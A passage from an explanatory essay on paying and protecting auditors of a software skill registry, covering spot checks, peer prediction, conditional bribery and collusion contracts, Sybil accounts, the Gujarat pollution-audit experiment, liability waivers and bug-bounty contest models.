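A registry that can occasionally use a trusted reviewer has a simpler option. With probability *p*, it pays an auditor based on how their report compares with the reviewer's. Otherwise it pays a flat amount. As with planted flaws, honesty can then be the auditor's best choice whatever the other auditors do.

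A hybrid would use the other reports by applying peer prediction whenever there was no spot check. Gao and colleagues prove that this is worse than the flat payment for every applicable peer-prediction mechanism they know of. The hybrid needs at least as many spot checks to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium as the flat payment needs to make honesty a dominant strategy, which is a much stronger guarantee.

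To see why, take the earlier numbers and suppose that trusted reviewers are always right. The registry scores each checked report by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, using the trusted report in place of the other auditor's. An honest auditor then averages 0.0168 points per checked skill, and a lazy one averages 0. If a point is worth $10,000, the honest auditor earns an average of $168 per checked skill. Checking 6% of skills therefore pays an average of $10.08 per inspection, enough to cover its $10 cost.

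Now suppose the registry pays for the unchecked skills by peer comparison at $700 a point. Honest auditors earn $10 on each of these, but auditors who all vote by the skill's name earn $350. Honest auditors make an average profit of 168*p* + 10(1 − *p*) − 10 per skill, and those who vote by name make 350(1 − *p*). Honesty pays better only if *p* is above about 69%, because the spot checks must outweigh the incentive to vote by name that the peer payments create.

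Gao and colleagues count the number of checks but not the size of the payments, because they have in mind grades or points. With real money, a mismatch on a checked skill would cost the auditor about $9,300 in this example, and even an honest auditor would have a mismatch in about 5% of checks. The payments have to be this large mainly because malicious code is so rare, so planting flaws among the checked skills would help.

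In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to "refute, or at least qualify" the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They rate a peer-prediction mechanism by the share of tasks an ideal spot-checker would have to check to motivate the same effort for the same money. In one set of simulations, 50 workers each judged 50 tasks, with five workers to a task, and the highest scorers earned the most. At a moderate level of effort, correlated agreement and two similar mechanisms did almost as well as checking half of all tasks against the truth.

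That result is impressive for a method with no access to the truth, but it doesn't address Gao and colleagues' question of what stops the whole group from abandoning the effort together. Xu and colleagues assume that workers report what they see and that everyone else is already making the same effort, then measure how strongly the scores reward one person for trying a little harder. Their simulated tasks also had four possible answers, each correct between 20% and 32% of the time. If only one skill in a hundred were malicious, agreement would be much weaker evidence of effort.

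### When there is nobody to trust

Spot checks need a trusted reviewer, and some systems are designed to work without one. Zhao and colleagues argue that checking an auditor's report on a public blockchain with no owner means bringing in a higher authority or holding another vote, whose voters need incentives too. Their mechanism settles all payments in one round, using only the reports. They cite Bitcoin as evidence that paying for agreement can work. Its miners earn a reward only if others build on their blocks, which is a kind of peer prediction, and the system has lasted. But they add that checking a Bitcoin block takes almost no effort, so miners have little reason to skip it.

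If a skill registry has an operator, the operator can plant flags and pay auditors directly for their reports on them. This gives a stronger guarantee than scoring auditors against each other.

Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if there is any chance, however small, that each task has a trusted participant who reports honestly and is right more than half the time, full effort and honesty become essentially the only equilibrium of their mechanism. Nobody needs to know who the trusted participants are. In theory this also rules out voting by name. But if trusted participants are very rare, an auditor who stops voting by name gives up a large, nearly certain reward to gain a tiny one, so in practice the group may be slow to leave the bad equilibrium.

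Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that needs less work from trusted reviewers. It arranges graders in a tree. Trusted reviewers check the top layer, and graders in each layer below are paid through peer prediction, which compares their reports with those of others. Graders at the top have a reason to be honest whatever anyone else does, which gives the next layer a reason to be honest, and so on down the tree. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the checks at the top are strong enough and all graders know which layer they are in.

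## How well do audit schemes withstand bribery and collusion?

A payment scheme that keeps auditors honest when they act independently can still fail under bribery, collusion or Sybil attacks. A developer may bribe auditors to approve malicious code. Auditors with no malicious intent may agree to skip inspections to save the cost. One party may also use Sybil identities to cast many votes, which requires no agreement with anyone else. These problems need different defences. A reward for betraying one's partners can break up a group of lazy auditors, but it is useless against someone who owns all the accounts.

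### A bribe that is never paid

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an unusually cheap bribe, which Buterin credits to Andrew Miller. The briber promises to compensate people who vote the briber's way, but only if their side loses.

Suppose five SIGIL auditors of equal reputation vote on malicious code, and approval requires three "safe" votes. An auditor on the losing side forfeits *S* = 2*R* instead of earning *R*, a difference of 3*R*. The developer therefore promises each "safe" voter 3*R* plus a small extra, *ε*, if the panel rejects the code, and nothing if it approves. The table shows what one auditor earns.

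| "Safe" votes among the other four | Votes "unsafe" | Votes "safe", no promise | Votes "safe", with promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | *R* | −2*R* | *R* + *ε* |
| 2 | *R* | *R* | *R* |
| 3 or 4 | −2*R* | *R* | *R* |

With the developer's promise, voting "safe" is never worse for an auditor than voting "unsafe" and usually better, so it is weakly dominant. How large an ordinary bribe an auditor will refuse depends on how they expect the others to vote, but here those expectations don't matter. If all five auditors vote "safe", the registry approves the code and the developer pays nothing.

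The developer must still show that it has the money. If "safe" loses, at most two auditors voted for it, so slightly over 6*R* is enough, or about $300 for a $50 reward. Shen and colleagues assume that a rational briber offers less than *S*. This offer is 1.5 times *S*, but a briber who expects "safe" to win has no reason to keep the offer small.

Because of the tie in the middle row, no auditor gains by switching when exactly two vote "safe", so there is also an equilibrium in which the developer pays 6*R* and the code is still rejected. The developer can remove this equilibrium by adding a token payment to "safe" voters when the code is approved.

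The briber's promise to pay must also be credible. A briber can make it credible with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. SIGIL unintentionally helps the briber by publishing each auditor's identity and vote, which the contract can use to decide whom to pay. A secret ballot would make this harder.

One of several remedies Buterin considers, proposed by Paul Sztorc, makes the losing side forfeit more in a close vote, up to the whole deposit. The conditional bribe still works, but the briber needs far more money. With the balances of 100 TC and rewards of 0.56 TC used in SIGIL's simulation, the required funds would rise from about 3.4 TC to about 201 TC. However, an honest auditor who narrowly lost a vote would also lose everything.

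Another remedy lets the next round of voters decide who gets paid for the current one, so that an attacker has to corrupt every later round as well. But if people expect the attacker to buy one distant round outright, voters in every earlier round also have an incentive to cooperate with the attacker. Voters could also try to take the briber's money by having just under half of them vote the briber's way. This fails because each voter does better by moving further toward the briber's side, which makes that side win.

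Buterin notes that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory and has survived, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic to leave attackers unsure of success. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even plain majority voting may be somewhat resistant to bribery. On a panel of five, three auditors who ignore the offer would defeat it and leave the developer owing the bribes, but this again relies on an honest majority.

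### What if someone discovers the malicious code later?

SIGIL can slash auditors after they approve the software, which weakens the attack. Let *e* be the probability that a re-audit reverses the approval, and assume as before that approving auditors keep their reward but lose 2*R*. An auditor whose vote decides the outcome now earns *R* by voting "unsafe" and, on average, *R* − 2*eR* by voting "safe". Voting "safe" is therefore no longer dominant if *e* is above zero.

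It doesn't stop the attack from succeeding. If the other four auditors vote "safe", the fifth still does better by joining them unless the chance of exposure is above about 58%. Below that, unanimous approval remains an equilibrium alongside the narrow rejection, and the outcome depends on how the auditors expect one another to vote.

Unless exposure is almost certain, the developer can make "safe" dominant again by also promising to cover the later slash. The attack is then no longer free, but it is still cheap. Covering five auditors costs 10*R* after a reversal, so if exposure is 10% likely, the average cost is *R*, or $50, for the whole panel. However, the developer has to keep $500 available for as long as a reversal is possible.

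Such insurance could give auditors a reason to expose the skill they approved. SIGIL gives a successful challenger 30% of the slashed money, which is 3*R* when all five auditors approved. If the rules let an auditor challenge through another account, any of the five could accept the developer's offer, expose the skill, collect 3*R* and have the developer cover the slash.

### Contracts that set colluders against each other

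In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) build a scheme around this kind of betrayal. A client pays two cloud-computing companies to do the same calculation and compares their answers. If the answers differ, a trusted arbiter repeats the work. The companies could defeat this check by skipping the work and agreeing on the same wrong answer.

Suppose each company puts down a $40 deposit and earns $10 for a calculation that costs it $6, and the arbiter charges $25. These numbers meet Dong and colleagues' conditions. Under their first agreement, the prisoner's contract, a company caught cheating loses its deposit, which covers the arbiter's fee, and the remaining $15 goes to the honest company.

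Colluders can respond with a colluder's contract. In this example, the company that proposes it (the leader) offers the other (the follower) a $2 bribe. Each also puts down a second deposit of $60, which it loses to the other if it breaks the agreement. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

| Answers sent to the client | Prisoner's contract only | With the colluder's contract |
|---|---|---|
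| Both correct | $4, $4 | $4, $4 |
| Leader wrong, follower correct | −$40, $19 | $20, −$41 |
| Leader correct, follower wrong | $19, −$40 | −$43, $22 |
| Both send the agreed wrong answer | $10, $10 | $8, $12 |

Under the prisoner's contract alone, a company earns more by sending the correct answer, whatever the other company does. If the other company is honest, the correct answer earns $4 and a wrong one loses $40. If the other company cheats, the correct answer earns $19 and the wrong one earns $10. With the colluder's contract as well, a company always does better by sending the agreed wrong answer.

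The client could offer more for honesty, but the companies could then raise their secret deposits. Dong and colleagues avoid this race with a traitor's contract, which rewards the first company to report the plot and lets it keep up appearances:

1. The follower waits until the leader has signed the colluder's contract.
2. It reports the plot to the client and signs the traitor's contract, and only then joins the collusion.
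3. It sends the agreed wrong answer openly, which protects its $60 and earns the bribe, and gives the client the correct answer under the traitor's contract.
4. The client calls the arbiter. Both companies lose their $40 deposits, but the client pays the follower $65, which covers the lost deposit, the fee and a $15 bonus.

A follower that betrays the leader ends up with $21, compared with $12 for staying loyal, and the leader loses $42. A company that falsely reports collusion forfeits the arbiter's $25 fee. Because each company expects the other to betray it, neither proposes collusion, and the only equilibrium is for both to do the work.

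The proof requires an arbiter who can establish the right answer, and it does not cover bribes from outsiders, although Dong and colleagues suggest that larger deposits could offset them. It also assumes that nobody can guess the right answer. But two lazy auditors can both vote "safe" without discussing it and will usually be right, so there is often no collusion to report.

Sheng, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *Proof of Diligence*, object that the traitor's contract covers only two parties and that its outcome may reveal the traitor. This is a serious problem when there are only two colluders, because if the client calls the arbiter even though their answers match, the leader knows that the follower reported the collusion. A better-drafted colluder's contract could confiscate the follower's deposit whenever the client did this.

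### Lazy collusion in a larger group

Sheng and colleagues study the same problem among "watchtowers", auditors who check the claims a rollup posts. Much as in Mamageishvili and Felten's scheme, a watchtower combines a secret key with a fingerprint of the rollup's whole calculation to find out whether it has won a bounty. Other watchtowers can check a winner's proof, and a watchtower that submits a false proof loses its stake. If watchtowers can't make binding agreements, checking honestly is a dominant strategy.

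If watchtowers can make binding agreements, they can collude to collect the usual bounties without checking anything. A leader makes up a random fingerprint, and every watchtower puts down a deposit that it loses if it submits anything else. All of them must join, since a single outsider would expose the false proofs. If they all join and the deposit is large enough, submitting the made-up fingerprint is each watchtower's dominant strategy. The game then has two equilibria. All the watchtowers are diligent in one and lazy in the other, and they earn more in the lazy one.

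The proposed remedy is a reward for the first watchtower to reveal the correct fingerprint. The whistle-blower keeps submitting the agreed false proof, so the others can tell that someone revealed the fingerprint but not who. Sheng and colleagues conclude that diligence is then the only equilibrium. In their example, ten watchtowers each pay 1 unit to check a batch of transactions, and settling a dispute costs 100,000 units. A collusion deposit of about 18,500 units is enough to keep the watchtowers colluding, but a reward of about 120,600 units ends the collusion. At their estimate of $0.006 per check, that reward is about $720. The rollup would rarely have to pay it if the prospect of a reward deterred collusion.

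However, colluders could punish a traitor without identifying them, through a contract that destroys everyone's deposit if anyone exposes the group. The whistle-blower's reward would then have to cover the lost deposit too, and the colluders could respond by making the deposit larger. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that their current design handles only fixed colluding groups. Against more adaptable ones, they propose moving watchtowers between rollups at random and creating the whistle-blower's contract only after the bounty period, so that a collusion contract can't refer to it.

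This remedy also works only if lazy auditing leaves evidence. A false fingerprint can be proven false, but a "safe" vote on benign code is correct even if the auditor never opened the file. Members of a lazy panel can therefore expose it only when the code is malicious or contains a planted flaw. Shelby's arrangement is better for the registry's purposes because its auditors exchange proofs that a computer can check, and a bound coalition there saves almost nothing.

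### Keeping the auditor's incentives secret

A briber also has to know how much to offer. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) shows that an employer can exploit this by varying how much its monitors stand to lose and keeping the amounts secret from the people they monitor.

Suppose a developer on a software registry gains $1,000 from malicious code and loses $2,000 if the auditor reports it. An auditor who takes a bribe has a 50% chance of being caught and losing their pay. If every auditor earns $2,000, taking a bribe means an expected loss of $1,000, so they refuse any bribe up to that amount. The developer can't profit by offering more, because the malicious code brings in only $1,000. A lower fixed wage would let the developer profit from bribery.

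Now suppose that half the auditors have $2,000 at risk and half have nothing, and the developer can't tell which is which. A tiny bribe works on the half with nothing at risk, but the other half report the developer, and the average penalty of $1,000 cancels the gain. A bribe large enough for everyone also costs $1,000. The registry therefore deters the attack at an average of $1,000 per auditor instead of $2,000. With the best spread of pay levels, the average falls to about $614, according to the formula in Ortner and Chassang's paper.

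Few people would inspect code for nothing, so instead of varying the pay, the registry can pay all auditors the same and privately tell some of them that it will recheck their work more often. Ortner and Chassang compare the idea to Operation Ampscam in New York, where police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes.

Secretly varying auditors' pay can backfire when the developer is already unsure how reluctant each auditor is to take bribes. If strong reluctance is more common than weak reluctance throughout the relevant range, fixed pay is better, because varying it leaves a few auditors who will accept small bribes. This makes the best policy hard to choose in advance. Counting reports of malicious code doesn't show which policy is best either, since reports can fall because there is less malicious code or because more auditors are taking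 bribes. Ortner and Chassang instead compare auditors with different incentives under the same scheme, and recommend shifting toward the incentives that produce more reports.

SIGIL calculates pay from a known formula, so it would need major changes to use this method. Secret pay would also be less effective against a conditional bribe offered to a panel, because a developer who expects to pay nothing can promise enough to satisfy the best-paid auditor.

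### Protecting auditors who speak up

Threats can silence an auditor, just as bribes can. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a suspect who can't see the monitor's report but can see whether an investigation follows. If investigations happen only after complaints, an investigation reveals that the monitor complained. A malicious developer can therefore threaten the auditor with severe retaliation after any investigation. The auditor keeps quiet, no investigation follows, and the developer never has to carry out the threat.

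The remedy is to investigate some people whom nobody has accused. The developer can then be investigated even if the auditor stays silent, so the developer sometimes has to carry out the threat, which it would rather avoid. Leaving some accusations uninvestigated can also help. The auditor's safety depends on the ratio between the investigation rates for accused and unaccused people, so investigating fewer of the accused lets the registry investigate fewer of the unaccused.

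In one example from the paper, corruption is worth 5 to the culprit and an investigation costs them 10. The solution is to investigate 50% of accused people and about 5% of everyone else. If the monitor reports the culprit, the investigation costs the culprit 5 on average, which cancels the gain. To keep the monitor quiet, the culprit needs a threat that would cost about 87 to carry out, and they would have to carry it out about 5% of the time. Adding the average cost of investigations brings the total to about 5, so the culprit gains nothing from corruption in either case.

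A registry could apply this by re-auditing approved skills at random, so that a re-audit would not show that someone had complained. Publishing every vote by name, as SIGIL does, would undo the protection. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also warn that investigations can hurt honest people, in which case more investigations may increase corruption by making honesty less attractive. Plausible deniability also protects malicious accusers.

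A field experiment suggests that deniability can matter a great deal. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone. According to VoxDev, they randomly assigned 2,245 workers either to direct questions or to a method that automatically recorded some answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. The second method raised reporting of threatening behaviour by 45%, sexual harassment by 271% and physical harassment by 290%, though under direct questioning the reporting rates for sexual and physical harassment were each below 2%. An auditor with an anonymous account may have less to fear from a developer than these workers had from the supervisors they were describing.

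### One party behind many accounts

Neither secrecy nor rewarding colluders who betray the others helps when one person owns all the accounts. SIGIL defends against this by giving new accounts little weight. Shen and colleagues tested this defence by simulating panels of five auditors, with 20,000 trials per setting. Malicious auditors voted to approve a malicious skill, and honest ones voted to reject it. The table shows how often the skill was approved.

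| Newcomer's reputation, as a share of the cap | 30% of auditors malicious | 40% of auditors malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (SIGIL's choice) | 0.18% | 0.84% |
| 30% | 1.58% | 4.95% |
| 40% | 2.79% | 7.89% |

The figures in the first row are close to the chance that malicious auditors fill all five seats, which would be 0.24% and 1.02% if each seat were filled independently. This makes sense if the honest auditors are well established, since one with a reputation above 267 can block four newcomers. But when a registry opens, its honest auditors are newcomers too. With equal reputations, malicious auditors need only three of the five seats, which they would get about 30% of the time at a 40% share.

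SIGIL may not assign panel seats at random either. Under its rules, auditors claim jobs, and the developer knows before anyone else when a new skill will appear. If the first five auditors to claim the job form the panel, a developer with five new accounts can take every seat and approve the skill unanimously. The developer would recover most of the publication fee, because SIGIL pays newcomers little and refunds the rest to the developer. The main risk would be a later slash totaling ten base rewards. Drawing auditors at random from a large pool would prevent this, and seems to matter more than the exact starting reputation.

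A patient attacker can also build up reputation before attacking. As shown earlier, a lazy account makes a small profit from the start if the other auditors are truthful, and its reputation grows until the owner needs it. Shen and colleagues argue that a group of Sybil identities is unprofitable because new accounts earn little and lose a lot, but this holds for accounts that keep voting against the consensus, not for lazy ones.

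The finding that SIGIL tolerates up to 40% malicious auditors comes from a separate simulation, in which Shen and colleagues ran 20 auditors through 100 rounds. Accuracy improved over time whether 20%, 30% or 40% of the auditors were malicious and coordinated. Beyond some share, colluders control the consensus, so they collect the rewards while honest auditors pay the slashes. Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, makes the general point that an attacker large enough to succeed against a consensus system pays nothing for the attack.

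As in the 600-round simulation, the attackers keep voting badly while their reputations collapse. A strategic briber would leave the auditors alone until a valuable skill came up, then make one conditional offer to the panel auditing it. Every auditor on the panel might have a perfect record, so the malicious share before the offer would be zero. A simulation with fixed types can't show how many would accept, because its honest auditors vote truthfully regardless of any offer. To find out, Shen and colleagues would have to let the auditors respond to offers and let the attacker choose the target, timing and size of the offer.

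## Does it matter who pays the auditor, and for what?

An auditor who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to approve bad code even if nobody offers a bribe. In many industries, the company under audit chooses the auditor and pays the bill. The auditor may lose that client by writing a harsh report and may attract others by being known as lenient. If the two sides settle the verdict in advance, the auditor can also skip the inspection, save the audit cost *c* and charge less than an honest competitor.

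A registry can avoid this conflict of interest by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a central pool. It can also pay outsiders a bounty for each flaw they find and nothing for a favourable verdict.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a central pool in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who cheated, but it gave most reports only a cursory look. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, though a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably skipped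 some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat $900.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

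The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these plants too. The table shows how many readings of airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant hired the auditor** | 73% | 19% |
| **Pool assigned and paid the auditor** | 39% | 14% |

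Auditors hired by the plants reported only 7% of particle readings above the limit, but 59% were above it on the repeat visits. Across all pollutants, about 29% of these auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems reported more violations at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

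About six months after the last audits, the new system had lowered plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Capping a few extreme readings in the comparison group shrinks the estimated drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

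The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got all the changes together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that they helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. The payments alone were also too small to explain honest reporting. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements added about $520 to an auditor's costs, while accuracy changed their pay by at most $350. A purely self-interested auditor would have kept inventing readings unless they also feared losing at least $170 in future income per audit.

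### From factories to code

The case for separating an auditor's income from the developer's wishes applies readily to software. SIGIL already sets auditors' pay by formula, but its auditors choose their own jobs. Random assignment would make it harder for a developer to find a friendly auditor, as it did in Gujarat.

Repeat checks would work less well for a software registry than for the plants in Gujarat. There, 44% of the repeat readings at plants that hired their own auditors were above the limit, so a repeat reading would soon contradict an auditor who always reported compliance. If 1% of a registry's submissions are malicious and it rechecks 20% of all submissions, only one in 500 is both malicious and rechecked. Duflo and colleagues describe their repeat visits as a substitute for Rahman's contract, in which the owner secretly changes what the monitor should find. This works because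 pollution varies a good deal by itself, but a registry of mostly benign code would still need planted flaws.

A registry also can't repeat a verdict on code the way the colleges repeated a measurement. A factory can't abandon its site and reopen under another name the next day, as the owner of a throwaway account can. The Gujarat plants are more like established software companies than attackers. Their pollution was a by-product they could pay to reduce, much as a company can pay to make careless code more secure.

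### Waiving liability after an audit

Software vendors often have little reason to spend that money. Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025), in *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software*, point out that vendors' contracts typically limit damages to the price of the software, so customers bear most of the harm. They propose making vendors liable for that harm, then waiving or capping the liability of any vendor whose software passes an audit.

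*Incentivizing Secure Software Development* (Huang, Biczók and Liu, 2024) models a vendor that volunteers for a series of audits. At each stage, the vendor can quit or stay and invest more in security. A vendor that passes is free of liability.

They find that a vendor that joins should never quit, and should invest either all at once or in increments. One reason to stay is that the vendor can't recover money already spent on security, but that spending still improves its chance of passing the next audit. Investing in increments makes sense when a failed audit costs little, because the vendor may pass before spending all it was prepared to spend.

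Waiving liability for vendors that pass an audit can make them invest more in security, but not if the standard costs too much to meet. Suppose that without audits, a liable vendor does best by spending $20,000 on security and has expected damages of $60,000, for a total cost of $80,000. If passing an audit removes all liability, the vendor will meet any standard that costs less than $80,000, even if that means spending almost four times as much on security. If the standard costs $90,000, the vendor will spend only $20,000, as it would without the audit.

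Errors lower the standard that a vendor is willing to meet. Suppose the audit wrongly passes half of the vendors that fall short. If the vendor spends its usual $20,000, it now expects to pay $30,000 in damages, for a total of $50,000, so it won't meet a standard that costs more than that. Retries make a wrong pass more likely. If an audit wrongly passes bad software 10% of the time and its errors are independent, a vendor that can try five times has a 41% chance of passing.

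Huang and colleagues likewise conclude that audits should be highly accurate but not very strict. They also compare the waiver to an insurance policy, and like insurance, it can weaken the incentive to prevent losses. Once the vendor has passed the audit, it no longer has to look for remaining flaws to avoid liability, and customers bear the losses again. Capping the liability instead of removing it would preserve some of the incentive.

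A waiver also makes it riskier to let vendors hire their own auditors. In the example, passing the audit is worth $60,000 to a vendor that has spent only $20,000 on security, so it would pay extra for a lenient auditor. Biczók and colleagues acknowledge that software auditing still lacks a standard process and an accepted authority.

### Is there any liability to waive?

A liability waiver doesn't help a vendor that wouldn't have been liable anyway. According to Biczók and colleagues, US law doesn't generally treat software as a product, so injured customers usually have to argue that the vendor was negligent. A few courts have recently treated apps or parts of them as products. The Biden administration called for shifting more liability to vendors in its national cybersecurity strategy, and a proposal in Lawfare would add automatic immunity for listed good practices and automatic liability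 for listed bad ones. Until something like this becomes law, American vendors have much less to gain from passing an audit than vendors in the model do.

In the European Union, by contrast, vendors will have plenty of liability to escape, but national governments may not be free to waive it. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, whether or not they were at fault. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026) says that countries generally can't set the level of protection above or below the directive's. A law that excused audited vendors would probably give less protection than the directive requires. Since the directive covers claims by individuals, a waiver might still be possible for losses that one business causes another.

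Neither legal system helps much against malicious skills. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and suing an anonymous account is rarely worthwhile.

### Paying only for flaws

Companies that run bug bounty programmes invite outsiders to look for security flaws and pay those who report one. A lazy auditor earns nothing from a bounty, because the company doesn't pay for a "safe" verdict.

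*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a bounty as a contest. A company invites *n* people to look for one flaw. Each person privately knows what a search would cost them and decides whether to take part. A searcher finds the flaw with probability *q*. If several people find it, one of them, chosen at random, receives the whole prize, *V*.

In equilibrium, people search if their cost is below a cut-off. Let *F* be the share of people below it. The cut-off is then

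*V* × [1 − (1 − *qF*)^*n*] / (*nF*).

The part in square brackets is the chance that someone finds the flaw, and *nF* is the expected number of searchers. Dividing the first by the second gives each searcher's chance of winning, so a person exactly at the cut-off breaks even.

Inviting more people lowers each person's chance of winning, which lowers the cut-off. In one of the paper's examples, a searcher finds the flaw half the time, and costs are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.25 times the prize.

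| People invited | Expected searchers | Chance that someone finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 48% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 79% |
| Unlimited | 3.2 | 80% |

Even an unlimited crowd misses the flaw one time in five, because people stay away when they expect too much competition. Much of the work in such a crowd is also duplicated, and about half of the people who find the flaw get nothing because someone else receives the prize. A large crowd is certain to find the flaw only if some people can search with almost no effort, or enjoy searching enough to do it anyway.

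A larger crowd can even do slightly worse. In another example, where most people's costs are close to the prize, the chance of finding the flaw falls from 31.1% with two people to 29.2% with four before it rises again. Gersbach and colleagues show that this problem disappears when the flaw is hard enough to find.

The best prize depends on what finding the flaw is worth to the company, *W*. If the crowd is very large and *c* is the lowest cost at which anyone can search, the prize that leaves the company best off is

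*V* = *Wc* × ln(*Wq*/*c*) / (*Wq* − *c*).

At this prize, the chance that someone finds the flaw is 1 − *c*/(*Wq*). Suppose finding it is worth $100,000 to the company, a search costs at least $1,000 and each searcher succeeds 10% of the time. The best prize is then about $25,600, for which the company can expect 23 searchers and a 90% chance of success. A larger prize would raise that chance, but the extra payout would exceed the benefit. If each searcher succeeded half the time, the best prize would be about $8,000, and the chance of finding the flaw would be 98%.

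### What happened when Google raised its bounties

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward for reporting flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for its least sensitive systems unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the six months after the change with the 18 months before it. The table shows monthly averages for two overlapping groups of valuable reports.

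| | Flaws per month, before | Flaws per month, after | Average reward, before | Average reward, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High or critical severity** | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
| **Reports of exceptional quality** | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

Reports of flaws in the most sensitive systems also rose, by three a month. There was no significant change in two other Google programmes that had kept their rewards the same. The higher rewards therefore probably caused at least some of the increase, although six months is a short period and the evidence is weaker for the total number of flaws.

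If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in severe flaws reported, Google spent about $93,000 more per month to get 5.4 more of them, or roughly $17,000 for each additional flaw. This is more than twice the new average reward, because Google also paid more for flaws that people would have reported anyway.

After the prizes increased, about as many new people joined each month as before, but a few of them were unusually productive, and experienced participants found more of the valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that many participants come across flaws by chance and care little about the exact reward, while professionals go where the pay is best. The contest model doesn't separate these two groups or let searchers choose between easy and difficult targets. The data count each flaw only once, so they don't show how much effort people duplicated.

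The figures predate the wide use of AI tools to find flaws. These tools should make bounties more effective in the contest model, because cheaper searching lowers *c*. But in 2025 they also produced so many worthless reports that reviewers were sometimes overwhelmed. Someone who sends a worthless report to a bounty programme usually loses nothing, whereas an auditor with a stake loses money for a wrong "unsafe" vote.

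### When nobody reports a flaw

If a bounty programme receives no reports, the software may be sound, people may have searched and missed a flaw, or nobody may have looked. The company can't tell which, because it sees only the reports. It has paid for discoveries, not for evidence that someone inspected the code, so it can't certify the software just because no reports came in.

A lack of reported flaws is least informative when people already trust the software. In the contest examples so far, everyone knew there was a flaw. If there might not be one, the expected prize is smaller and fewer people search. The next table applies this to the earlier example with an unlimited crowd, where the cheapest search costs a quarter of the prize and succeeds half the time.

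| Chance of a flaw, before the contest | Expected searchers | Chance of finding it if it exists | Chance of a flaw, after no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.1 | 64% | 59% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 31% | 51% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 50% |

At 50%, even a searcher with no rivals would expect to win only a quarter of the prize, which just covers the cost of the cheapest search. As in the verifier's dilemma, nobody has a reason to look, so a lack of findings is not evidence that there is nothing to find.

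A prize ten times as large would attract about 20 searchers, each with the same 50% chance of finding a flaw, and a lack of reports would then be strong evidence that the software was sound. But this conclusion depends on the 50% figure, which the company can't know for a flaw that nobody has found. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) notes that discoveries become harder as a programme goes on, so a programme that has stopped receiving reports may only have run out of easy flaws.

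A skill registry would need very large bounties. If 1% of skills are malicious and a $50 inspection catches malicious code half the time, the bounty must be at least $10,000 for a search to be worthwhile, even without competition. With a bounty that large, a developer could make money by uploading malicious skills for a partner to report. The registry could prevent this by taking the bounty from the developer's own deposit, but few honest hobbyists would deposit $10,000 to publish a free skill.

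The company can also pay some experts to search regardless of the prize. According to *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes*, a summary of an earlier version of the contest model, this can make a bounty more efficient even though it discourages some others from joining. Planting a known flaw can also help, and it makes a lack of reports easier to interpret. If nobody reports the planted flaw, the company has little reason to believe that anyone would have found a real one.

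## What do these models say about verifying AI systems and their work?

AI can enter these games in three ways. Someone may have to show that they ran an AI computation, an AI tool may do the auditing, or an AI system may write the code that needs auditing. The existing theory fits the first case best, because repeating the calculation on another computer can settle who was right.

### Did anyone run the model?

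A customer who pays a stranger to run a large AI model can't easily tell whether the answer came from that model or a cheaper one. The stranger could attach a cryptographic proof, but according to Conway, So and colleagues (2024) in *opML*, producing one takes more than 1,000 times the memory and computation of running the model. They cite a language model with only one million parameters, for which the proof took about 80 minutes.

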